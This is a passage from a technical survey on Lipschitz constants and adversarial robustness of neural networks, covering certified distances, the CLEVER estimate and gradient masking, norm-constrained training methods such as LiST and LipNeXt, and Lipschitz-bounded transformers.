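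In the small ReLU network from the beginning, neuron A is inactive at the input (0.2, 0.8) and the output is 0.9, so the second class, with its fixed score of 3, wins by 2.1. Dividing this margin by the global constant of 8.2 gives a certified distance of about 0.26. But A stays inactive within a distance of R = 0.42, and there the constant is only 1.1. Dividing the margin by 1.1 gives about 1.9, which is more than R, so the certified distance is limited to 0.42. The nearest input that changes the classification is 0.70 away.

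The certified distance cannot exceed R, but a larger R may include steeper regions, which would raise M_R and could reduce the distance. If the margin is 2 and M_R is 1.5 for R = 0.5, 2.5 for R = 1 and 4 for R = 2, the certified distances are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5.

A small slope at the input is no substitute for a small M_R, as Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks showed. A steep slope at the input can also be misleading. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the local constant of the networks it examined was large only in a small neighbourhood of each sample. A small step in the steepest direction changed the output quickly, but large steps changed it much less per unit of distance.

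Comparing outputs for pairs of ordinary inputs can miss such steep spots, because the inputs are usually far apart. In one of Khromov and Singh's small networks, the largest ratio of output change to input change between two training points was 8.8, while the steepest slope at a training point was 19.4. A robustness certificate requires an upper bound on the slope throughout the neighbourhood of an input. Methods such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local compute this bound, whereas CLEVER estimates the local constant from sampled slopes, so its estimate may be too low.

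## Tests of the estimates against adversarial inputs

If a network's Lipschitz constant is small relative to the margin, small changes to an input cannot alter its classification. A designer might also use the constant to compare networks, expecting the one with the smaller estimate to resist attacks better. Researchers have tested this expectation by training one architecture in several ways and by comparing different architectures. An estimate may track the effect of a training method but still rank architectures wrongly, because architectures also differ in the scale of their scores and in how loose the estimate is.

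### Training with smaller layer norms

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether smaller layer norms make image classifiers harder to attack. They used the largest row sum of a layer's weight matrix (the total absolute weight into one neuron) and the largest column sum (the total absolute weight out of one neuron). All neurons in an output channel of a convolutional layer share weights, so only one row sum per channel needs computing. For a layer with 512 input and 256 output channels, computing the largest row sum 100 times took 0.018 seconds, compared with 255 seconds for the spectral norm by power iteration.

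They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with methods that shrink the norms, including weight decay and singular value clipping, which caps each layer's spectral norm. Their own method, norm decay, adds the average row-sum or column-sum norm of the layers to the training loss. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracy was close to zero for all these networks when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so they compared the networks at a limit of 1. The table shows the accuracy on attacked images for different caps on the spectral norm.

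| Network | No cap | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 35.2% | 44.1% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.4% | 35.2% | 35.6% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 28.8% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 27.7% | 28.5% |

Smaller norms did not consistently make the networks more robust. Only ResNet-18 improved under most of the norm caps, and VGG-11 and RegNetX became less robust under every one.

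Liang and Huang conclude that shrinking the norms can slightly hurt robustness. At the strongest setting in their main comparison, which leaves out the cap of 0.1, every method made every network less robust, but at the three weaker settings, 22 of the 48 networks were more robust than the version with ordinary training. Many of the differences were only a point or two, and each setting has only one result, so the weaker settings show no clear effect. Accuracy on ordinary images usually improved, by up to 2.6 points.

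Batch normalization complicates the interpretation because it can cancel a change in the scale of the weights. Liang and Huang observed that the factors in the batch normalization layers sometimes grew very large as the other norms shrank. They repeated the norm decay experiments with these factors capped at 5. The weaker settings again had little effect, while the stronger ones often reduced robustness further or prevented the network from learning.

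They also trained the same architectures with three kinds of adversarial training. The first used images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and moves back into the allowed range after any step that leaves it. The others were adversarial logit pairing, which also pushes the scores for an image and its altered version closer together, and TRADES. The norms of the layers were similar to those in the ordinary networks or larger, even where the adversarially trained networks were much more robust. This is better evidence than the small differences in the first experiment, but it concerns the norms of single layers and does not show that the Lipschitz constants near real images were also as large.

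### Why a robust network can have a large Lipschitz constant

Liang and Huang prove that a network can have large layer norms without having a large Lipschitz constant, and that it can have a large Lipschitz constant without its output changing sharply near real inputs. Large layer norms are therefore not enough to infer that a network is fragile.

Suppose one layer multiplies its first signal by 1,000 and its second by 0, and the next layer does the reverse. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1,000, so the product bound is a million. But the output is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

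The proof that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large constant has two steps:

1. Images of different classes must be more than twice the attack size apart, so that no altered image is within reach of two classes. A function that returns the correct class number for every image within reach of an attack is then continuous on these images, and a suitable network can approximate it to within 0.1. Rounding the network's output always gives the correct class.
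2. The same network can also approximate chosen values outside the range of possible images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The proof asks for an output of −1.1 where all values are between 2 and 3, and of 0.1 where they are all between slightly more than 3 and 4. Even with an error of 0.1 on each side, the output must rise by at least 1 across the gap. The slope grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

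The steep region in this proof lies where no image can be, but a steep region could also lie between real classes. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a classifier that switches abruptly halfway between two training examples. This classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet an attacker has to move either example at least half the distance between the two to change its predicted class.

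A network with a single input can show the same effect with a finite constant. Suppose the difference between its two scores is −0.5 for inputs up to 0.4995 and 0.5 for inputs from 0.5005, with a straight line of slope 1,000 in between. At the input 0.3, the certificate from the global constant covers a distance of only 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, although the classification does not change until the input moves by 0.2. The slope is 0 everywhere within 0.199 of the input, so a local certificate covers that whole distance.

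This is consistent with the certificate, which is a sufficient condition for robustness. A large Lipschitz constant only shortens the certified distance, and the input may be robust well beyond that distance.

A robust classifier does not need a large Lipschitz constant. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images with different labels in four datasets, using the maximum norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack size is 0.031. In each dataset, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual attack size after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

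They then built a robust classifier for any classes that are at least 2r apart. The score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. For an unaltered image, the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. A change smaller than r shifts each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

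Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, which is about 9.4 for the distance measured in CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues state this limit for the neighbourhood of each image, but their proof uses only the triangle inequality, so the limit holds for all inputs.

However, the construction requires knowing where all possible images of each class lie, including those outside the dataset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. In the family of problems it constructs, a perfectly robust classifier always exists, and a learning algorithm can always find a classifier that is perfect on unaltered data because the sign of one input gives the label. The algorithm may still be unable to learn the robust classifier from the data.

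### Local constants and training methods

Yang and colleagues also compared the local smoothness of networks trained with different methods. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training, which adds images without human labels to the training data, produced the networks that were smoothest around the data and most robust. With each of these methods, networks performed much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES and robust self-training narrowed this gap, improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked test images, and made the networks smoother around the test images.

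This supports using local constants to compare training methods, but it does not prove that smoothness caused the robustness. In adversarial training, a network learns to classify altered images correctly, which may make its output smoother as a side effect. The dropout result is somewhat more informative because smoothness and robustness improved together even though dropout does not train on altered images.

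*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) proposes a measure that limits the slope only near chosen examples and allows sharp changes at the boundaries between classes. It reports that the measure correlated with robustness across several training methods on CIFAR-10 and Imagenet32, a version of ImageNet with small images. This agrees with the argument against global constants, since a classifier has to change its output somewhere between two classes.

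*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes certified upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants by working out which values each neuron's sum can take. At the input (0.2, 0.8), for example, neuron A in the small ReLU network from the beginning has a sum of −1.2. Its incoming weights have a Euclidean length of about 2.83, so an input change of length 0.1 can shift the sum by at most 0.283. The sum therefore stays negative, so A stays inactive and the method can set its slope to 0. The method repeats this layer by layer, using the tighter slope limits to bound the later sums.

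In a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was about 3 × 10^10, while the slope at the centre of the tested region was 0.0015. The local Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than this slope. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the region, their most accurate bounds approached the slope, so these bounds were nearly exact for very small regions.

They then trained two networks with the same architecture on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One was trained ordinarily and the other with Jacobian regularization, which penalizes the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Both classified at least 98% of the test images correctly. For eight attack sizes, from Euclidean length 1/256 to 1/2, they measured how often a PGD attack succeeded on the test images and computed certified local constants at 20 randomly chosen inputs.

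The regularized network had a smaller average constant and a lower failure rate at every attack size. But the eight sizes are not eight independent tests, because they all compare the same two networks. An unrelated quantity would have had a 50% chance of being smaller for the more robust network. Jacobian regularization also directly reduces the slopes that the estimate bounds, so a smaller estimate was expected. The experiment shows that the method detects this kind of smoothing, but not that it can predict the robustness of networks trained in other ways.

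Xu and Sivaranjani also computed robustness certificates for the regularized network. On average, the distance certified using the local constants was 6.14 times the distance certified using the product bound. Both guarantees apply to the same classifier, so this result does not depend on a comparison between networks.

### Estimating a local constant from samples

Certified bounds are hard to compute for large image classifiers. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, replaces the bound with a statistical estimate. For a given image and a class that an attacker might aim for, it works as follows:

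1. It picks random points in a ball around the image and computes the slope of the difference between the two class scores at each point.
2. It records the steepest slope in each batch. In the experiments, there were 500 batches of 1,024 points and the ball had a radius of 5.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This is one of three families of distributions that can describe the maximum of many random samples, and it has a finite upper end. CLEVER uses this upper end as the local Lipschitz constant.
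4. It divides the score difference at the image by this constant, as in a certificate. The result, limited to the radius of the ball, is the CLEVER score.

A higher score means that an attacker should need a larger change to the input. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the changes found by two attacks on 11 networks. Under the Euclidean norm, the stronger attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose the wrong class.

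CLEVER's score can exceed the smallest change that fools a network, so it is not a true lower bound. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded with a change smaller than the score for up to 25% of the images with Inception-v3 and up to 4% with ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues report that, for Inception-v3, the gap between the score and the size of the change was fairly small.

Some errors were larger on smaller networks. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, with the second most likely class as the target, the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262, but the average CLEVER score was 0.599. The score therefore overstated the network's robustness by more than a factor of two.

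The way CLEVER picks random points may contribute to such errors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in a ball with that many dimensions, almost all the volume is near the surface. With a radius of 5, about 99% of uniformly random points are more than 4.99 away from the image. CLEVER therefore measures slopes almost entirely outside the region where the attack found its examples. The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but the fit can be good even when the samples miss a steep region.

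### Hidden gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. His counterexample adds a step that rounds every pixel up to a multiple of 1/255 before the first layer. This barely changes an image, so the network remains about as easy to fool. But its output is constant between the rounding levels, so the slope is 0 at almost every point. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as it would for a constant function.

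CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which the rounded network lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with short ramps. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, its slope is five times that of the original network. Narrower ramps are steeper, but random samples are less likely to land on them. The true constant can therefore become very large while CLEVER's estimate of it stays near 0, even though the network's actual robustness has hardly changed. A certificate based on the true constant would then guarantee much less robustness than the network has, and the CLEVER score would be far too high.

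Goodfellow also pointed out that limited numerical precision can hide slopes unintentionally, citing Brendel and Bethge's work on saturated sigmoids. CLEVER does not flag this. Hidden slopes were also common in practice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences presented at a single machine learning conference relied on gradient masking, which leaves an attacker without useful gradients.

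Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), arguing that it is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can keep the rounding step when computing the output but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the slopes.

The test used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer classifier, and 100 ImageNet images. One version of the network reduced each colour value in the image from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression. The rounding therefore no longer inflated the score.

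They also noted that CLEVER uses the class scores before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but its slope is close to zero when one score is much higher than the others. With two classes and a margin of 20, the slope of the winning probability is about 2 × 10^(−9). Using the scores directly avoids this problem at the output, but sigmoids in earlier layers can still saturate.

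The reply therefore answers the objection when the designer knows about the masking and can bypass it, but a designer may not notice masking that arises by accident. The estimate is still not a guarantee. The reply also introduces a second version of CLEVER, which combines the slope at the image with the largest nearby curvature. It estimates that curvature from samples, so it can miss a sharp change just as the first version can.

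### Comparisons between architectures

The CLEVER experiments also allow a small test across architectures. The table shows averages for three ImageNet classifiers under the Euclidean norm. Each cell gives the size of the change the Carlini–Wagner attack needed, followed by the CLEVER score.

| Network | Least likely class as target | Random class | Second most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 / 0.524 | 0.595 / 0.466 | 0.287 / 0.234 |
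| ResNet-50 | 0.767 / 0.357 | 0.647 / 0.299 | 0.212 / 0.134 |
| MobileNet | 0.837 / 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.439 | 0.190 / 0.144 |

For random targets, CLEVER ranked the three networks in the reverse order of the attack results. Across all three kinds of target, it put five of the nine pairs in the wrong order, about as many as random guessing would. Three networks and 100 images are too few to show that CLEVER cannot rank architectures, and some of the differences were tiny. The attack may also have missed smaller adversarial changes. But these results do not support Weng and colleagues' view that the scores match the robustness measured by attacks, at least for comparisons between architectures.

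The smaller networks gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network had a higher score than a convolutional one, and an attacker who could aim for any wrong class needed a larger change to fool it. On MNIST, the fully connected network again had the higher score (0.82 compared with 0.72), but the attack needed a smaller change (1.11 compared with 1.50).

CLEVER did better when the convolutional architecture stayed almost the same: its score moved in the same direction as the required change in three of four comparisons. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier version produced, raised both the score and the required change on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Putting an upper limit on ReLU lowered both measures on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it raised the score from 0.72 to 0.83 while the required change fell from 1.50 to 1.34.

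On ImageNet, CLEVER ranked the networks incorrectly partly because its error differed from network to network. With random targets, the attack needed a change 2.2 times as large as the CLEVER score for ResNet-50, but only about 1.3 times as large for Inception-v3 and 1.4 times for MobileNet. As a result, ResNet-50 had the lowest CLEVER score, although the attack needed the largest change to fool it.

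## Networks trained to keep the Lipschitz constant small

Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training is a more direct test of whether a smaller constant causes robustness than comparing finished networks, which cannot settle the question. The limit also makes certificates quick to compute. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and running it once on an input gives a certified distance equal to the margin divided by √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods by whether they impose the limit in the training loss, in the construction of the layers, or in the rule that updates the weights.

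### Penalizing and capping the spectral norm

A weight matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values. The largest is its spectral norm. In the small ReLU network from the beginning, the weights into A and B have singular values of 3 and 2.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix W to the training loss:

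(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix, the penalty is zero exactly when every singular value is 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The matrix must first be scaled down to a spectral norm of at most 1, because a singular value of 3 would become −9.

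Each training step on the classification error moves the singular values away from 1 again, and repeating the correction until it converges would be too slow. Parseval networks therefore meet the limit only approximately. If each of 50 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product bound is 11.5.

Spectral normalization limits a weight matrix's largest singular value by scaling down the whole matrix. With a limit of 2.5, it changes the singular values 3 and 2 to 2.5 and 1.67, although 2 was already below the limit. Capping the singular values at 2.5 would lower only the 3. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) approximates a cap by applying x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to every singular value. With α = 0.1, a value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 falls by only about three millionths of its size.

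Liang and Huang's norm caps did not consistently improve robustness, but batch normalization in their networks could enlarge the signals again. A robustness certificate requires a limit on every operation, including normalization and skip connections.

Such a limit also restricts the effect of errors that start inside the network. If a neuron crashes and all later layers have a constant of at most 1, the output changes by at most the value the neuron would have sent. But the margins in these networks are also small, so the classification may still change. A bit error in a weight can also raise the constant above the limit.

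### Layers that preserve length

The product bound can be far too large even when every layer has a spectral norm of 1. In the earlier example, two layers that stretched different directions had a bound of 1 but a true constant of 0.1. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1, so they stretch no direction more than another. An orthogonal W satisfies WᵀW = I, so ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖², which means W preserves the length of every vector.

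For any square matrix V, the matrix exponential of A = V − Vᵀ, which is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Every value of a gives a rotation, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust V freely. The Cayley transform replaces the infinite sum with a matrix inversion, but Luo and colleagues point out that it cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. For example, it cannot produce a 180-degree rotation in two dimensions.

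Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead change the update rule. At each step, they multiply an orthogonal weight matrix by the exponential of a small matrix of the same form as A, so the product stays orthogonal. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the sum approximate the exponential well enough. The remaining errors accumulate, so the method restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

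Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if it has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the image. Their proof has a gap, and the statement is false for tiny images. For example, the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserve length on a row of three pixels. The statement does hold for a 3 × 3 convolution on images at least five pixels wide and high. Instead of using ordinary convolutions, LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

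### ReLU, sorting and the limits of constrained networks

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of a vector, but ReLU does not, because it sets negative sums to zero. During training, the gradient passes back only through active neurons, so it shrinks over many layers, much as signals do under LeCun initialization. The larger weights of He initialization would prevent this, but they would violate the Lipschitz constraint.

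For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the incoming weights (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1) both have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both by √2 to meet the constraint of 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which has half the slope.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a remedy in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). Their activation function, GroupSort, splits a layer's sums into groups and sorts each group in descending order. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the signal and of the gradient. In the example, the scaled weights give x/√2 and −x/√2, which GroupSort turns into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Outgoing weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, as *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural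 networks* (2020) notes. One way is to sort a sum together with the constant 0 and keep the larger value.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, accepted that robust classifiers with small Lipschitz constants exist, but argued that the methods then used to compute the constant had theoretical and practical limitations. Later work suggests that these limitations come partly from the design of the network. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any function that satisfies the same Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues caution that this proof uses the maximum norm and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm.

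Skip connections also remove the restriction. The residual layer x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any single-output function that meets the same bound. Brau and colleagues say the case with several outputs is still open.

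The choice of norm also affects how small the weights must be. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons can be orthogonal with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1. Its spectral norm is 1, but the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 10. Limiting these sums to 1 requires making the weights ten times smaller, while limiting the spectral norm to 1 leaves them unchanged.

For classification, a limit of 1 is even less restrictive. Béthune and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that dividing all of an L-Lipschitz classifier's scores by L gives it a constant of 1 without changing any prediction. The earlier classifier based on distances to the nearest image of each class also shows that separated classes do not require steep scores. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) takes the existence of an ideally robust function as reason to hope that training can reduce the loss in accuracy,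 but training may still fail to find that function.

### Training for a large enough margin

The constraint limits how large the margins can be. With two classes and a margin of 0.2, the softmax gives the higher-scoring class a probability of only 55%, so the cross-entropy loss stays high even when the classification is correct. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.02 before the softmax raises this probability to 99.995%. By choosing the temperature, the designer controls how much a further increase in the margin lowers the loss.

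The loss can also target a particular certified distance, commonly a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For L = 1, this requires a margin of √2 × 0.14, or about 0.2. A hinge loss penalizes only the shortfall, so a margin of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.05 and any margin above 0.2 gives a loss of zero. Alternatively, training can subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's score, so that the original score has to exceed every other class's score by more than the offset.

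The GloRo method adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest score plus the required margin. Suppose the required margin is 0.2. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.7, the extra class scores 0.9, which is below the top score, so the prediction is certified. If they are 1.0 and 0.85, the extra class has the highest score, 1.05, and the classifier abstains. Later loss functions reduce the reward for images that already have more than enough margin, so training can concentrate on the rest.

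### What the constraint costs

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained constrained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits L. The table lists tested and proved robustness separately because they refer to different sizes of change. The tests used AutoAttack with changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, and the proofs cover changes up to 36/255.

| Limit L | Ordinary images | Tested at 0.5 | Proved at 0.14 |
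|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Lowering the limit from 128 to 4 raised accuracy under attack by 19 percentage points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 10 points. Lowering it further to 1 reduced both accuracies, because a network cannot be robust on images it misclassifies even without an attack.

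This is the clearest evidence here that constrained training can increase robustness. But the constant alone cannot be the cause, because rescaling the scores would change the constant without changing any classification. In effect, the experiment varies the loss. With a low limit, the network can reduce its loss only by increasing the margin relative to the constant. Chiron and colleagues therefore treat L and the temperature as interchangeable.

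Certified robustness can also be far lower than measured robustness. The network with L = 128 withstood the attack at distance 0.5 on about a third of the images, but had certificates for fewer than 1% of them, even at distance 0.14.

Chiron and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks with the same attack, norm and perturbation size. Standard adversarial training reached 61.9% accuracy under attack and 87.0% on ordinary images, compared with 53.0% and 76.9% for their most robust constrained network. However, adversarial training provides no proof that a stronger attack would fail. The difference in accuracy may not be due to the training method alone, because the adversarially trained network used the standard ResNet-18 rather than the constrained version.

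### Adjusting the limit during training

The best limit is hard to know in advance, so Chiron and colleagues developed Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) to choose it through calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 80%. LiST works as follows:

1. It sets aside a tenth of the training images and trains on the rest for one pass.
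2. It finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on the images set aside. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.
3. It replaces L with L/T and repeats the process. An overconfident network therefore gets a tighter limit.
4. When L stops changing, it fixes the limit and continues training on all the images.

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz limit L rose, then settled at about 35. Starting L anywhere from 0.01 to 10 gave final limits within 3% of each other. The final limit was lower with fewer training images, falling to 5.2 for 1,000 images, so it is not a fixed property of the architecture.

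The resulting network classified 86.6% of ordinary images and 43.3% of attacked images correctly. The main comparison gives its certified accuracy at 36/255 as 34.5%, but another table gives 25.8% for what seems to be the same setting. This difference is much larger than the reported variation between runs.

Selecting a network for its calibration does not give the most robust one. To increase robustness, Chiron and colleagues added an offset of 3 to the loss, which produced the 53.0% accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy of 63.1%. These results are close to those for a fixed limit of 4, which had slightly higher accuracy on ordinary images. LiST's main advantage was better calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the fixed limit.

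### The best certified accuracy so far

In Hu and colleagues' comparisons of Lipschitz networks, LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy for most of the perturbation sizes tested. All perturbation sizes in the table are Euclidean lengths.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary images | Size of change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 36/255 | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
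| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for larger changes | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

These distances are small. A change of length 36/255 spread equally over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than one level on the scale from 0 to 255.

Part of the progress comes from size and data. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model has two billion parameters. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, used generated images to reach 40.7% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255, half a point less than LipNeXt. At a distance of 1, LipNeXt's lead is larger, as the earlier network in the comparison had 14.2%. On CIFAR-10, generated images helped LipNeXt because its larger versions otherwise overfitted, which raised accuracy on ordinary images but lowered certified accuracy.

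Depth did little harm in these networks, as expected when every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, with input changes of size up to 1, going from 8 to 64 layers of the same width raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave 26.8%. When every network had a billion parameters, 32 layers did best at 30.0%, but 8 and 128 layers were less than 1.5 percentage points behind.

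Randomized smoothing also gives certificates, by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking a majority vote over the network's answers. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leading methods for Euclidean changes. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs thousands of runs per image, and its certificates can be wrong, with a probability typically kept below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues' results tables include only Lipschitz networks, so they can't be used to compare the certified accuracy of the two approaches.

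A certificate from a Lipschitz network can also be wrong if the software computes the constant incorrectly. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified distance too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 30 layers, the distance is about 35% too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference software for GloRo. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.4% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although more than 98.4% of them had adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the low-precision arithmetic used throughout its training.

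### Transformers

Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded, as a small example shows. Each token (a word or part of a word) receives a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on products of tokens. Suppose each token is a single number, the three tokens are 0, 10 and −10, and each weight is proportional to e raised to the product of two tokens. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. If it changes to 0.1, its products with the other two become 1 and −1, and its output rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, a change of 0.01 has about the same effect on the weights, but the output rises by about 57, or 5,700 times the change. This factor grows without limit as the tokens get larger.

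To get a finite bound, Newhouse and colleagues modified the transformer in several ways:

1. They removed layer normalization and divided GELU by its steepest slope.
2. They reduced the products inside attention, so that attention has a constant of at most 1 when its inputs have a norm of at most 1.
3. They replaced each skip connection x + block(x) with a weighted average, ((N − 1)/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x), where N is the number of layers. If the block's constant is 1, the average also has a constant of at most 1, while the ordinary sum could double an error.
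4. After every training step, they limited the spectral norms of the weights, scaled for the width of each layer. They used Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so that a cap can reliably undo any excess.

They then calculated how large the signals in each layer can become and used these limits to bound the whole model's Lipschitz constant. The table shows how accurately the models predicted the next token.

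| Model and text | Upper bound on the constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer, internet text | none | 39.4% |

The small model's 60% can't be compared with the other results because the text is different. On internet text, a bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The model that matched the ordinary transformer had a bound too large for any useful certificate, and it needed four times as much training text.

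The bound grows so quickly because the weighted average prevents growth only when each block's constant is at most 1. If each of 12 blocks had a constant of 100, each layer could multiply an error by 9.25, and all 12 together by about 4 × 10^11. The true constant is probably much lower than 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest signal in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The weight limits also let the model train stably without layer normalization, whereas the same modified model diverged without them.

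Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to altered inputs only on much simpler networks. They compared two fully connected networks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one with an upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant and the other with an upper bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of ordinary images correctly. Under larger attacks, the network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy, and its confidence in the correct class fell more gradually. But the networks also used different optimizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Brau and colleagues know of no transformers with certificates at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.
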